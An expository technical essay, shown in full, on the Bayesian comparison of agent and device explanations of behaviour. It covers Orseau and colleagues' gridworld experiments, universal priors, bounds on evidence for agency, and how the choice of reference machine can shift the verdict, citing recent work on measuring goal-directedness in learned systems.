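Allowing agents to change goals has the largest effect in the 2018 experiments. On one path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The negative log probability of this path is 64.49 nats under the device mixture and 92.14 under the agent mixture when each agent keeps one goal throughout, so the odds are about a trillion to one for the device. Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. This lowers the agent mixture's figure to 30.30 nats, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one for the agent.

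After 20 steps with four goals on the list, the penalty for a switch is about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats, which is small compared with the penalty for predicting half the path wrongly. Orseau and colleagues used switching only for this path, because it made little difference on the others. They did not let devices change tables midway, so they did not treat the two classes equally.

An observer unsure whether agents change goals could split the agent weight equally between the two versions. This would lower the log evidence for an agent by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas leaving out the switching version lowers it by nearly 62. Listing an explanation that turns out to be useless lowers the evidence only through the weight it takes from the others, but the loss from omitting one that works has no such limit.

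### The split between the classes

Giving agents and devices a prior probability of 1/2 each treats the two classes equally, but not the individual explanations within them. If the observer gave each of the four goals and each of the 4^24 error-free device tables the same prior weight, the prior odds against agents would be 4^23 to 1, or about 32 nats. The direct route to the magenta balloon and the slow route to the blue one would then both be classified as "device" by more than 20 nats.

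Few people would defend that prior, which makes agency improbable merely because more tables are easy to list. But an equal split also needs a justification, such as experience with similar systems. Without one, the observer can report the break-even prior, which readers can compare with their own. On the direct route, the verdict is "agent" for anyone whose prior probability that the triangle was an agent exceeded about one in 945. The effect of the split stays the same as the record grows, unlike the penalty for a badly chosen context.

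### Later comparisons on learned systems

The closest later experiment is in Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They compare two methods of producing a policy, which here is a table with one action for each state. The first method picks a table at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. With ten states and four actions there are about a million tables, so a policy scores 100 if the second method produces it about once in 10,000 tries.

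Calculating that probability directly would mean considering every reward function. Xu and Rivera instead trained a classifier to tell which procedure produced a policy, using equal numbers of examples from each. If the classifier gives probability p to the reward-based procedure, the ratio is p/(1 − p). They used 10,000 small random environments, with an optimal policy for half of them and a random policy for the other half. The most informative feature was whether the policy chose actions that leave the system in the same state, which optimal policies tend to avoid.

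They also vary the prior over rewards. In a "sparse" version, only some transitions carry any reward, as a rough substitute for simplicity. In their appendix, they warn that random tables may be too easy to beat, so that scores bunch up at the extremes, and they propose intermediate baselines. The choice of baseline can decide the verdict. Suppose a policy has a probability of one in a million as a random table, one in 10,000 under ordinary random rewards and one in 100,000 under sparse rewards. The sparse-reward explanation then beats the random table by a factor of ten but loses to ordinary random rewards by the same factor.

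Xu and Rivera extended the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies on mathematics problems, computing the training loss on either every token (a word or part of a word) or one random token per sequence. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copies by their internal activations. On models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, the classifier correctly placed those trained on ten tokens between the other two kinds. This is evidence that the training method leaves a detectable trace. Whether the trace is related to goals depends on an analogy between sparse loss and sparse reward, which the experiment doesn't test.

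More recent studies mostly measure how well goals fit, without comparing them to a competing class of devices. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a reward function from pairs of outputs, one from a language model trained to be less toxic and one from the original. They start with a bell-shaped prior centered on zero for each reward weight, and measure how much the distribution narrows over successive batches of data. Narrowing shows that the data favor some rewards over others, but not that a reward explains the outputs better than a rule such as "avoid these words", because the comparison includes no such rule.

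Even a utility function that summarises one kind of record very well can be a poor guide to what the same system does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to the choices of seven language models between pairs of outcomes, in four subject areas. The utilities predict 94.4% of choices held out from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and area. Yet the paper's subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap".

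In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study a setting closer to the balloons. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, then placed them in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Using one score per object, they correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Testing on left-out pairs also protects against flexible explanations, since a model that only memorised the other pairs would do badly. But a list of scores is also a short rule for choosing between two visible objects, so its success supports a device that follows such a rule as much as it supports an agent. Separating the two explanations would require a device class with its own predictions for the same mazes.

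*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in a gridworld with optimal ones. The model performed well when the experimenters changed the grid without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The study also notes that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of a goal. This is the error-rate problem again, because an observer has to decide in advance how incompetent a system can be and still count as pursuing a goal.

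Observers have a great deal of background knowledge to help with such decisions about people and animals. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that much less is known about language models, both about the strategies they may have learned and about incidental influences such as prompt format. Behaviour alone is therefore often not enough to decide between explanations, and the abstract recommends using evidence from inside the model. In the gridworld comparison, such evidence could justify a particular list of device features, which the observer otherwise has to guess.

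## Why more data need not settle the question under a universal prior

An observer who worries about leaving out a good explanation can include every possible one. In the most general version of the method that Orseau and colleagues describe, the devices are all possible programs, weighted by length. This *universal* prior gives some weight to every rule that a computer could follow.

She no longer has to guess what a device can react to, but she does have to choose a reference machine. With enough data, her predictions stop depending on that choice, but the odds between agents and devices mostly still depend on it. Both results follow from the same mathematics.

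### Predictions recover from a bad start

Suppose some program d of 200 bits gives the correct probabilities for a system's outputs. Its prior weight is 2^(−200), so the device mixture's total loss exceeds d's by at most 200 bits:

−log₂ M_d(record) ≤ −log₂ d(record) + 200

After a million steps, that comes to at most 0.0002 bits per step. If d is deterministic, every step on which the mixture gave the actual output a probability of 1/2 or less accounts for at least one of the 200 bits, so there can be at most 200 such steps.

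On another machine the same program might take 500 bits. The early predictions could then be worse, but the total loss would still be finite. Even when the program is very long, learning need not be slow throughout. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one image with a description length of about a million bits. The mixture may predict the first copy badly, but it will make very few errors on the later ones.

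*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains why predictions based on different reference machines converge with probability 1. Each machine's mixture gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other's gives it, so any event with zero probability under one also has zero probability under the other.

These guarantees apply only to the exact mixture, which no algorithm can compute. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose average log loss is slightly worse than the ideal, by η bits. For a program with prior weight w, the exact mixture's total squared error is on the order of log(1/w), but an approximation can add an error on the order of η/w. If w is one in a million and η is 0.01 bits, the exact mixture's error is about 20, while the approximation's can be about 10,000. This is the worst case, and the extra error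 averaged over the prior is only on the order of η.

Orseau and colleagues cite the bound for the exact mixture when they write that "the subjective prior bias quickly vanishes with evidence". But the bound compares the device mixture with the best single device and does not involve agents.

### Two mixtures that agree about the future

For the lamp that is always on, the device list had two entries, "always on" and "random", each with weight 1/2. Suppose the agent list has eight error-free goals with equal weight. One of them, keeping the room lit, requires the lamp to be on, and the other seven require it to be off. After the lamp has been on for one step, the odds are 6 to 1 for the device. They fall to 4.5 to 1 after three steps and are very close to 4 to 1 after ten.

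By then both mixtures assign a probability close to 1 to the lamp staying on, so a thousand more observations will leave the odds at 4 to 1, the ratio between the prior weights of "always on" (1/2) and "keep the room lit" (1/8). With 80 goals instead of eight, the odds would have settled at 40 to 1.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) collects the general theorems behind this. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q a mixture used to predict them. The ratio Q/P is a *martingale*, meaning its expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Since it can't be negative, it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. If the limit is zero, the data have decisively refuted Q in favor of P. If the limit is positive with probability 1, Q's predictions about the entire future converge to P's, as Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962.

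Under a mild condition the converse also holds, so a mixture that fully learns to predict a system falls only finitely many bits behind the truth. If the agent mixture and the device mixture both learn to predict it, the odds between them settle at a finite value. Because both shortfalls are finite, early bias fades from the predictions but remains in the odds.

Choosing the single best explanation instead of averaging doesn't help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that if an observer always selects the explanation with the smallest sum of description length and log loss, her selection can change infinitely often.

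### The cap on evidence for an agent

Consider a program that computes the agent mixture for the gridworld. It contains the map, the four goals, the planner and the formula for averaging over error rates. Given the record so far, it returns a probability for each possible next move. That makes it a device. If the program takes c bits, it is already on the list of devices with weight 2^(−c), so for every record

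M_d ≥ 2^(−c) × M_g

The evidence for an agent, log₂(M_g/M_d), can therefore never exceed c bits, however long the record or purposeful the behaviour looks. An observer whose prior odds against agents are greater than 2^c to 1 will never conclude that an agent is the more probable explanation.

If the observer also weights goals by their length, the program doesn't need to store a list of them. A device that copies an agent then consists of a general part (the planner, the environment model and the error formula) followed by the goal. The general part is the same for every goal, so its length sets the cap on the posterior odds. Orseau and colleagues note that the device prior contains an "interpreter" for all agents, which limits the extra length needed to describe any agent as a device. They do not derive the limit on the posterior odds, but they suggest a prior that also accounts for computation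 time.

A reference machine that can express planning in a short program puts a low cap on the evidence for agency that any behaviour can provide. Suppose the gridworld program takes 5,000 bits. The slow route to the blue balloon yielded 16.6 bits of evidence for an agent in 66 moves, and at that rate it would take about 20,000 moves to reach the cap. A cap that high would make no practical difference, because nobody needs odds of 2^5000 to 1. But if the reference machine has a built-in three-bit instruction for "act as an agent with the following goal", the cap is three bits, so the odds for an agent never exceed 8 to 1 and the probability never exceeds 89%.

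The same limit applies to description lengths. The phrase "the optimal policy for utility function U in environment ζ" describes a policy in length K(U) + K(ζ) + O(1), where O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on U or ζ and is roughly the length of the planner. Measured by length alone, an optimal agent's behaviour can therefore exceed its goal in complexity only by the length of the environment model and the planner, even if working out the best action would take longer than the age of the universe. This undermines the hope of recognising agents by behaviour that is far more complex than their goals.

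Writing down the weights of AlphaGo's policy network would take at least 3.9 million bits, but a much shorter device program can predict the network's moves as well as the goal "it wants to win at Go" does. The program can search every continuation of the game and allow for random errors, exactly as the formal planner would. Suppose it takes 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits. It could never finish computing a move in practice, but a prior based only on length ignores running time. The evidence for an agent is then at most about 16,000 bits, less than half a percent of the figure based on listing the weights.

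Rathmanner and Hutter present the general result as an advantage of the universal mixture. On average, the universal mixture falls behind any computable mixture by at most that mixture's description length plus a constant. This holds even for mixtures over continuous families, such as all possible biases of a coin, most of which no program can compute. The result is useful for prediction, but it makes agents harder to tell from devices, because the device class can match the agent class's predictions to within this bound.

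### When no program computes the agent mixture

The cap follows only if some program computes the agent mixture or approaches its probabilities from below. The second case is enough because the 2018 list also includes such "semi-computable" devices. A mixture over a few goals in a known maze easily meets this condition, but a mixture over the most general class of agents does not. Orseau and colleagues point out that giving every reward function a length-based weight would amount to "inverting" AIXI, an idealised agent that plans optimally under a universal prior over environments. AIXI is incomputable, so the device list need not contain a copy of this agent mixture.

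A different limit still applies to any system that a computer could simulate. Suppose a program of m bits gives the system's true output probabilities. The device mixture gives any output at least 2^−m times its true probability, so the evidence for an agent can exceed m bits only if the agent mixture gives the observed output more than its true probability. This is impossible if the system is deterministic, because the true probability is then 1. If the system is random, it can happen by chance, but the chance that the agent mixture's probability is 1,000 times the true one at any given step is at most one in 1,000, the same bound as for a single goal against blind guessing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves a long-run version, in which the chance that the ratio of the two probabilities reaches c infinitely often is at most 1/c. The evidence for an agent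 will therefore rarely exceed m bits by more than about ten bits.

Replacing the exact device mixture with something computable removes this protection. Neth uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed how to construct, for any computable predictor, a sequence of 0s and 1s that it predicts badly. At each step, one calculates which symbol the predictor gives the lower probability and makes that the next symbol. The predictor never does better than guessing, although the sequence follows a definite rule.

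Suppose a system always produces whichever of two outputs is less likely under the observer's computable device mixture. An agent could have this as its goal. The mixture's log loss is at least one bit per step. After 100 steps without a mistake, the explanation with this goal has a total log loss of only log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, so it leads by at least 93 bits before the observer subtracts the penalty for its prior weight. The lead grows for as long as the system continues this behavior. No computable system can do this to the exact universal mixture, because no program can calculate which output is less likely under that mixture.

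Neth's own conclusion is about predictions. Two computable approximations can rule out different sequences, in which case their predictions need not converge. Each may even assign some probability to shared evidence driving them toward maximal disagreement. Observers who can only use approximations therefore can't rely on long-run agreement even about the next output, unless they have agreed on more than the general approach.

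### What it costs an agent to copy a device

Copying also works in the other direction. Take a deterministic device d of ℓ bits, and a utility function that gives a reward of 1 whenever the latest output is the one d would have produced and 0 otherwise. This is a contrived goal, and its length is ℓ + b bits, where b is the fixed cost of saying "reward agreement with the following program". The best action is always d's output, with no ties. If the system follows d for T steps without exception, averaging over all error rates gives the record the probability

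∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^T dε = 1/(T + 1)

The device gave the data a probability of 1, so the agent copy trails the device by b + log₂(T + 1) bits. The second term is 4.7 bits after 25 steps, 10 after a thousand and about 20 after a million. The same construction works for every deterministic device, so it limits the evidence for all of them together.

The circling triangle's margin was 28 bits after 25 steps when the list held only the four balloon goals. When the list also included every contrived goal, each weighted by its length, the evidence for a deterministic device on a circle of that length could not exceed b + 4.7 bits.

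The logarithm comes from the assumption about mistakes. After t − 1 perfect steps, the agent explanation still assigns probability 1/(t + 1) to a mistake on step t. These small losses never stop, but they add up so slowly that ten more bits require a record about a thousand times as long. If the observer instead gives half of the prior weight to agents that never make mistakes and spreads the rest over all error rates, the total penalty for copying never exceeds b + 1 bits, and the evidence for deterministic devices is also capped. Over a very long record, the agent-or-device question for a flawless machine therefore depends on how the prior treats mistakes, which is odd.

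Banning contrived goals would not prevent the copying if the observer also has to consider what the agent believes. The proof by McGregor and colleagues relied on an environment that punishes any departure from the observed behaviour. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that even AIXI can believe in such an environment, for any computable policy, under a universal prior they call "dogmatic". As long as AIXI follows the policy, it receives the same inputs as it would if departures went unpunished, so it never gets evidence against the belief. AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects very little reward from following it.

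An agent with false beliefs could have an ordinary goal and still behave like an arbitrary device. The gridworld experiments exclude this possibility because the planner uses the true map of the maze. An observer usually does not know what an animal or a trained neural network believes about its environment.

### Devices that behave at random

Some random devices are much harder for an agent to copy. Suppose a system produces one of four outputs at each step, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% whatever the input. A short program can describe this system. The agents of the 2018 method can only divide the outputs into best and not best, with equal probabilities inside each group. They come closest by treating the two most common outputs as tied for best, with 35% each, and giving the other two 15% each.

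The difference puts the agent explanation behind the device explanation by 0.035 bits per step on average, which adds up to 35 bits after a thousand steps and about 35,000 after a million. Averaging over a short list of goals doesn't help the agent explanation, because a weighted average can't give the record a higher probability than the best goal on the list does. In this comparison more data does settle the question, because the evidence for the device grows in proportion to the length of the record.

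When there are only two outputs, an agent can easily copy some random devices. A lamp that is on 70% of the time looks exactly like an agent that wants the lamp on and errs 30% of the time.

The result for four outputs also depends on keeping the list of goals short. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a universal mixture over random processes equals, up to a constant factor, a mixture over deterministic ones. In their analogy, someone knows that a cat is behind one door and a dog is behind the other, and is 60% sure that the cat is behind the first. Each possibility is definite, but their weighted average is a probabilistic prediction. A random device is likewise equivalent to a weighted average of fixed lists of outputs.

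If the observer allows every computable goal, she also allows a goal that rewards producing one particular list of a million outputs. For the four-output system, describing a typical list takes about 1.85 million bits, so the goal has an extremely small prior weight. But the random device gives that list a probability of about one in 2^(1.85 million), so the two explanations are penalized almost equally. The goal is penalized further by b, by 20 bits for the possibility of mistakes, and by fewer than 30 bits for specifying where the list ends. The evidence for the random device is therefore at most about 50 bits plus a constant, whereas the short list of goals allowed 35,000 bits.

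The goal that fits the record is a list that nobody could have written down before seeing the record, and it predicts nothing after the record ends. It is a bad explanation, but the Bayesian sum still includes it because every possible list gets a weight in advance, and one of them must match the record.

### Where the odds end up

Data can still separate explanations whose predicted probabilities keep differing, even if the difference never changes the observer's best guess. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, two hypotheses give the symbol 1 a probability of 1/3 and 1/4. The best guess is always 0 under both, so they make the same errors. But if the first is true, the evidence for it grows by about 0.025 bits per step and reaches 100 bits after about 4,000 steps. An observer can use such differences to choose between two devices, or between two goals that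 imply different actions. She can also reject a short list of goals when the system does something that none of them predicts.

More data need not settle the question when both classes contain an explanation that predicts the system equally well. Suppose that on one observer's machine the shortest such device takes 300 bits and the shortest such goal takes 250. Apart from a slowly growing penalty for possible mistakes, the odds settle at roughly 50 bits in favor of an agent. On another observer's machine, the device might still take 300 bits but the goal 350, and the same record would leave the odds at roughly 50 bits in favor of a device. Both observers would by then predict the next output equally well, so seeing more of the same behavior would not bring their verdicts together. Whether they can disagree this much depends on how much the two lengths can change from one machine to another.

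## How far a change of reference machine can move the verdict

In the last example, switching to a machine on which the goal was 100 bits longer turned a 50-bit lead for the agent into a 50-bit lead for the device. The translation constant between the two machines limits how far the odds can move, so an observer who knows it can test a verdict without repeating the calculation on the second machine.

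### A test for stability

Let c be the translation constant between machines U and V, so that no description length differs by more than c bits between them. A device's weight on V is then at least 2^(−c) times and at most 2^c times its weight on U. The device mixture is a weighted sum, and if every weight in a sum changes by a factor of at most 2^c, so does the sum:

2^(−c) × M_d(on U) ≤ M_d(on V) ≤ 2^c × M_d(on U)

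The same holds for the agent mixture, as long as the new machine changes only the weights of the goals. In the worst case, one mixture's probability rises by a factor of 2^c and the other's falls by the same factor, so the odds change by a factor of 2^(2c). A verdict with a margin of more than 2c bits on one machine therefore stays the same on the other. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the record.

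The weights 2^(−length) usually add up to less than 1, and some observers will want to rescale each class so that its weights add up to exactly 1 by dividing each mixture by the total weight of its class. That total can itself change by a factor of up to 2^c. Each rescaled mixture can then change by a factor of up to 2^(2c), which Li and Teng write as 4^c, and the odds by up to 2^(4c), so the safe margin rises to 4c bits.

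For large c this is too pessimistic. The total weight of a class cannot exceed 1 or fall below the weight of its simplest member. If the simplest device and the simplest goal each take at most 10 bits on both machines, rescaling moves the odds by at most 20 bits, so a margin of 2c + 20 bits is enough.

Even 2c can overstate how far the log odds can move. If every description is 100 bits longer on V than on U, then c is 100, but no verdict changes, because both mixtures shrink by the same factor. The log odds can move by at most the difference between the largest and smallest changes in description length, counting a shortening as negative. In the example with the string 0110, switching from language A to language B lengthened the negating description by four bits and shortened the mirroring one by two. With c = 4 the bound is eight bits, but the log odds moved by six, from four bits in favor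 of negation to two bits in favor of mirroring. For universal machines, the difference is at most the length of an interpreter for V on U plus the length of an interpreter for U on V.

### The gridworld margins in bits

Orseau and colleagues report their margins in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits. The last two columns give the largest translation constant at which each verdict would be certain to hold after a change of reference machine.

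| Path | Margin (bits) | Largest safe c, raw weights | Largest safe c, each class rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 28.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Turning at walls | 24.9 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 9.9 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 16.6 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Changing targets, with switching agents | 49.3 | 24.7 | 12.3 |
| Random moves | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

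This example is only an illustration, because the gridworld priors were not derived from a reference machine, so there is no translation constant to compare with these figures. But an observer with a machine-based prior could easily get margins of this size, and the question is whether real translation constants are small enough to leave the verdict unchanged.

For a sense of scale, *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents very compact interpreters for a language in which every program consists of functions applied to other functions. The function that applies its input to itself takes eight bits, 00011010, and one version of a universal machine written in this language takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes.

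That figure indicates how much space a complete interpreter takes even in a language unusually well suited to the job. It is not a translation constant, because running a language on itself requires no interpreter. If translation took 232 bits in each direction, the safe margin would be 464 bits, more than nine times the largest margin in the table. The slow route to the blue balloon yielded about a quarter of a bit per move. At that rate, the triangle would need about 28 such trips, or about 1,850 moves, before the verdict was safe.

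A verdict that fails the test may still be correct, and even robust. Switching between two ordinary programming languages will probably lengthen the descriptions of many goals and devices by similar amounts, so much of the change will cancel out, though the observer has no guarantee that it will.

For some pairs of machines, no record could pass, because the evidence for an agent is capped. For example, if the program for the agent mixture takes 5,000 bits on U and 2,000 on V, then c is at least 3,000 bits and the safe margin is at least 6,000, which is above the cap on U.

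### A machine built for one answer

The translation constant can be as large as a designer wants. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, a philosophical paper on when parts make up a whole, describes how to take any finite string and any universal machine U and build a machine V that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, V prints the string, which is stored inside it. If the bit is 0, V passes the rest of the input to U. V is still universal, because it can run every program for U with one extra bit added at the start. The string's description length on V is one bit.

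Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, applies the same trick to a string recording the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, random input would produce that string with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). On the rigged machine, the probability is more than 1/2.

The stored string can also be the description of a goal. Suppose "reach the magenta balloon" takes 200 bits on U. On a machine that stores this description, the goal takes one bit and everything else takes one bit more than on U, so the log odds between this goal and any device move by 200 bits toward the goal.

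A designer can favor a device in the same way. Let V store a device that lists the 66 moves of the slow route to the blue balloon. This device predicts the record with certainty and has a weight of 1/2, so the device mixture's log loss is at most one bit. The agent mixture's log loss on that route was 103.9 bits. If that loss stays the same, the verdict changes from 16.6 bits in favor of an agent to at least 102.9 bits in favor of a device. Storing the shorter route to the magenta balloon in the same way gives a device a lead of only 15.3 bits, so a longer record does not limit how far a designer who has already seen it can move the verdict.

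If the designer hasn't already seen how the system behaves, fixing the reference machine in advance rules out the crudest kind of rigging, which is to store the system's exact moves. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^k explanations can have lengths of k bits or less, so a machine can make only a few explanations short, and a list of 66 moves stored in advance would match the triangle's actual route only by luck. But the designer could still store a goal such as "reach the magenta balloon" on a mere suspicion that the triangle is pursuing it.

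Petersen's machine also makes the shift larger than it would be in most programming languages, because the stored goal is available only as a complete program and other programs can't use it as a part. In an ordinary language with a built-in name for the goal, any program could call that name, so a device that combines the planner with the named goal would also have a short program. This device would predict the same moves as the agent explanation. Adding a name for a goal could therefore favor the agent over this device by little more than the length of the planner.

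### What the modelled agent believes

The reference machine determines the weights of the devices and the goals, and the 2c bound covers both. It can also affect the beliefs of the modelled agent. If the agent explanation describes a universal reasoner such as AIXI, which plans under a length-based prior over environments, then changing the machine changes what the agent expects to happen, and so which actions each goal predicts.

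Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. One of their constructions is an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. With two possible actions, every program on their machine must begin with m extra bits, which the machine uses to swap some of the agent's actions before the environment responds. Averaged over all swaps, no action affects what follows, so every action is equally good. An agent explanation that used to predict m moves correctly now predicts them no better than coin tosses, so it loses about m bits in the comparison. But running U on this machine also takes m extra bits, so a shift of this size would still be within the 2c bound.

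The "dogmatic" prior is worse. It makes AIXI follow some policy π, by making it expect punishment otherwise, whenever AIXI expects more than a small reward ε from following π. Leike and Hutter calculate that the interpreter for running the ordinary machine U on the dogmatic one is only −log₂ ε bits long, rounded up, which is ten bits for ε = 1/1000. The interpreter in the other direction is K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) bits long, plus a constant, so it can be fairly short if π is a simple rule such as "turn right at walls".

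Suppose the longer interpreter takes 500 bits, so that 2c is at most 1,000, and a system with four possible actions follows the rule for 1,000 steps. Suppose also that, for some goal, a universal reasoner with ordinary beliefs would have a single best action at every step, and that this is never the action the rule gives. On U, explaining the record by this goal means counting all 1,000 actions as mistakes, each spread over three actions. On the dogmatic machine, every one of those actions is the best one for the same goal. The difference is 1,000 × log₂ 3, or 1,585 bits, which is already more than 2c. After 2,000 steps with the same two machines, it is 3,170 bits, so no bound that depends only on c is possible here.

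Leike and Hutter also name exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to fear later punishment, and it succeeds on prediction tasks whatever the prior. In a class of environments where every mistake is reversible, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead eventually acts almost optimally. The third route is less of a concern for an observer who can assume one of these cases. She can eliminate it entirely by specifying the agent's environment model herself, as in the gridworld, and keeping it fixed when she changes machines, but she then has to justify that model.

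Measures of a system's competence, rather than its beliefs, also depend on the reference machine. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had earlier defined a system's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by description length. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

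### Attempts to choose a machine

The verdict's dependence on the machine would matter little if one machine were the right one. One proposal is to use a small machine. Petersen cites the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, which recommends any universal machine with fewer than 30 entries in its table of rules (the number of states times the number of symbols). Petersen takes the idea to be that a minimal machine builds in no preconceptions, like the priors some Bayesians look for that carry no information.

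A small table limits how much a designer can hide in it. With 29 entries and at most 58 possible instructions per entry (a symbol to write, a state to enter and a direction to move), the table holds about 170 bits, too few to store a million coin tosses. But two machines with small tables can still give different verdicts. The translation constant depends on the length of the program that makes one simulate the other, and a small table doesn't guarantee that this program is short. Even a constant of 170 bits would require a margin of 340 bits.

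Another proposal is to require that a candidate machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. A machine of Petersen's kind can simulate the standard machine with one extra bit, but it fails the test if its stored string is long, because the standard machine then needs a long interpreter to simulate it. Leike and Hutter object that this only replaces the choice of reference machine with the choice of standard machine. Their results suggest a second problem, because the dogmatic machine for a simple rule has fairly short interpreters in both directions and could pass.

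The demand is still useful for the weights. If several observers agree on a standard machine and admit only machines within k bits of it, then a verdict with a margin above 2k bits on the standard machine holds on every admitted machine, even if the observers disagree about which machine is most natural.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by deriving a probability for each machine from how easily other machines emulate it. In the coin-toss example, the rigged machine needs only one bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs a million bits to emulate the rigged one. If a universal machine is fed random bits, then after each bit it behaves like some other machine for the rest of the input. This gives a random walk from machine to machine, which can be restricted to universal machines. If the share of time spent at each machine settled down, those shares would be natural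 probabilities, and unnatural machines would presumably have small ones.

The shares do not settle to fixed values. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, which he compares to a computer virus. The i-th machine reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The chances of leaving the chain are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they shrink so fast that the walk has a 29% chance of never leaving.

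A second proof shows why repairs are unlikely to work. Applying the same computable one-to-one relabelling of strings to every machine's output does not change how the machines emulate one another. Probabilities based only on emulation must therefore be equal for a string and all its relabelled versions, and since there are infinitely many of these, each would have a probability of zero. Some restricted sets of machines have stable shares, but relabelling turns any such set into another that works equally well.

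Müller illustrates relabelling with a box of gas, whose state one can write with either the positions or the velocities first. In the gridworld, a relabelling could swap the code for "reach the magenta balloon" with the code for an arbitrary utility function. We can't tell which coding is the original from how machines emulate one another. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The argument is convincing for methods that use only relations between machines, but it doesn't apply to an observer who has outside reasons for a particular coding, such as knowledge of what the system's builders were trying to make.

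Rathmanner and Hutter propose using such knowledge directly. They concede that for any short record and any continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation. To counter this, they add a large body of prior knowledge, ideally all of science. The observer can give it to the machine as an extra input when she measures description lengths, or place it before the record as if it were earlier observations. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory.

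Supplying the knowledge as an extra input shortens the program for a goal like "win at Go", because the program can look up the rules. But a machine of Petersen's kind can ignore the input and print its stored goal, so the general guarantee is still 2c.

Suppose the observer places her knowledge in front of the record, and it includes long records of similar systems that both mixtures have learned to predict. The choice of machine then makes little difference to how either mixture predicts the new record. But the two mixtures also predict it almost identically, so the new record barely changes the odds between them. The odds from the earlier records still depend on the machine. If the observer discards those odds and starts again at even odds, her verdict will be nearly the same on every machine, but it will also be close to a tie.

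### When nobody can compute the prior

So far, both observers have known the exact description lengths. In practice they can only approximate them, which leads to a dilemma that Neth poses for length-based prediction in general. Defenders of such prediction answer objections to the choice of machine by saying that predictions on different machines converge, and they answer the objection that the prior is incomputable by appealing to computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge, so defenders who rely on them can no longer use convergence to answer objections to the choice of machine. Approximations may fail to converge even if everyone agrees on the machine, because the same prior can be approximated in different ways.

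The stability test has a similar weakness. Suppose each observer searches for short programs until some time limit. The length she finds for each explanation is too long by some unknown amount, at most δ bits. The safe margin becomes 2c + 2δ, but she can't determine δ, because she has no general way to rule out a shorter program.

Neth considers two possible solutions. One could accept only approximations that agree on which sequences are impossible. These would converge, but each would rule out some computable sequences in advance, which a universal prior was meant to avoid. Alternatively, one could treat the incomputable prior as one's real opinion and the approximations only as tools for calculating it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem but doubts that a physical system can hold an incomputable opinion.

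Rathmanner and Hutter argue in defence that an ideal can guide practice even if nobody can reach it. No computer will ever search the complete tree of chess games, yet Deep Blue's partial search was enough to beat the world champion in 1997. This is a fair point about usefulness, and Neth is willing to grant it. But we can judge a chess program by whether it wins. If two approximations predict a system equally well and differ only on whether it is an agent, we have no comparable result to show which is better.

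A more modest reply works for verdicts on finite data, because the derivation of the 2c bound needs neither convergence nor a universal prior. If two computable priors cover the same list of explanations and their weights never differ by more than a factor of 2^k, switching between them cannot reverse a verdict with a margin above 2k bits. The observers must still agree on the list and on roughly how plausible its entries are, which fits Neth's view that agreement requires shared assumptions about the world.

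Li and Teng consider an approximation that people can actually build, a neural network trained to predict sequences. One way to train it is on the output of random programs for some universal machine U. Suppose its log loss is η bits above the ideal, and someone then tests it on environments drawn from the prior of another machine V. Compared with the ideal predictor for V, its total squared error, averaged over these environments, is higher by an amount of order

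c + 4^c × η

With c = 10, Li and Teng's full formula limits the extra error to about 14 for a perfectly trained network, about 21 for η = 0.000001 bits, and about 7,900 for η = 0.01 bits. With c = 232, the factor 4^c is nearly 10^140, and no realistic amount of training would make the bound informative. Li and Teng acknowledge that the constants may be large. A real network could still do far better, because the bound is only an upper limit.

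By the same theorem, taking half of the training data from each machine avoids the exponential factor. The limit for tests on V then falls to about 0.9 at η = 0.01, whatever c is.

An observer comparing agents with devices can do something similar by averaging the weights from U and V. Each mixture's log loss is then at most one bit higher than on the better of the two machines. The new odds lie between the odds on U and the odds on V, so if both machines lead to the same verdict, the average does too.

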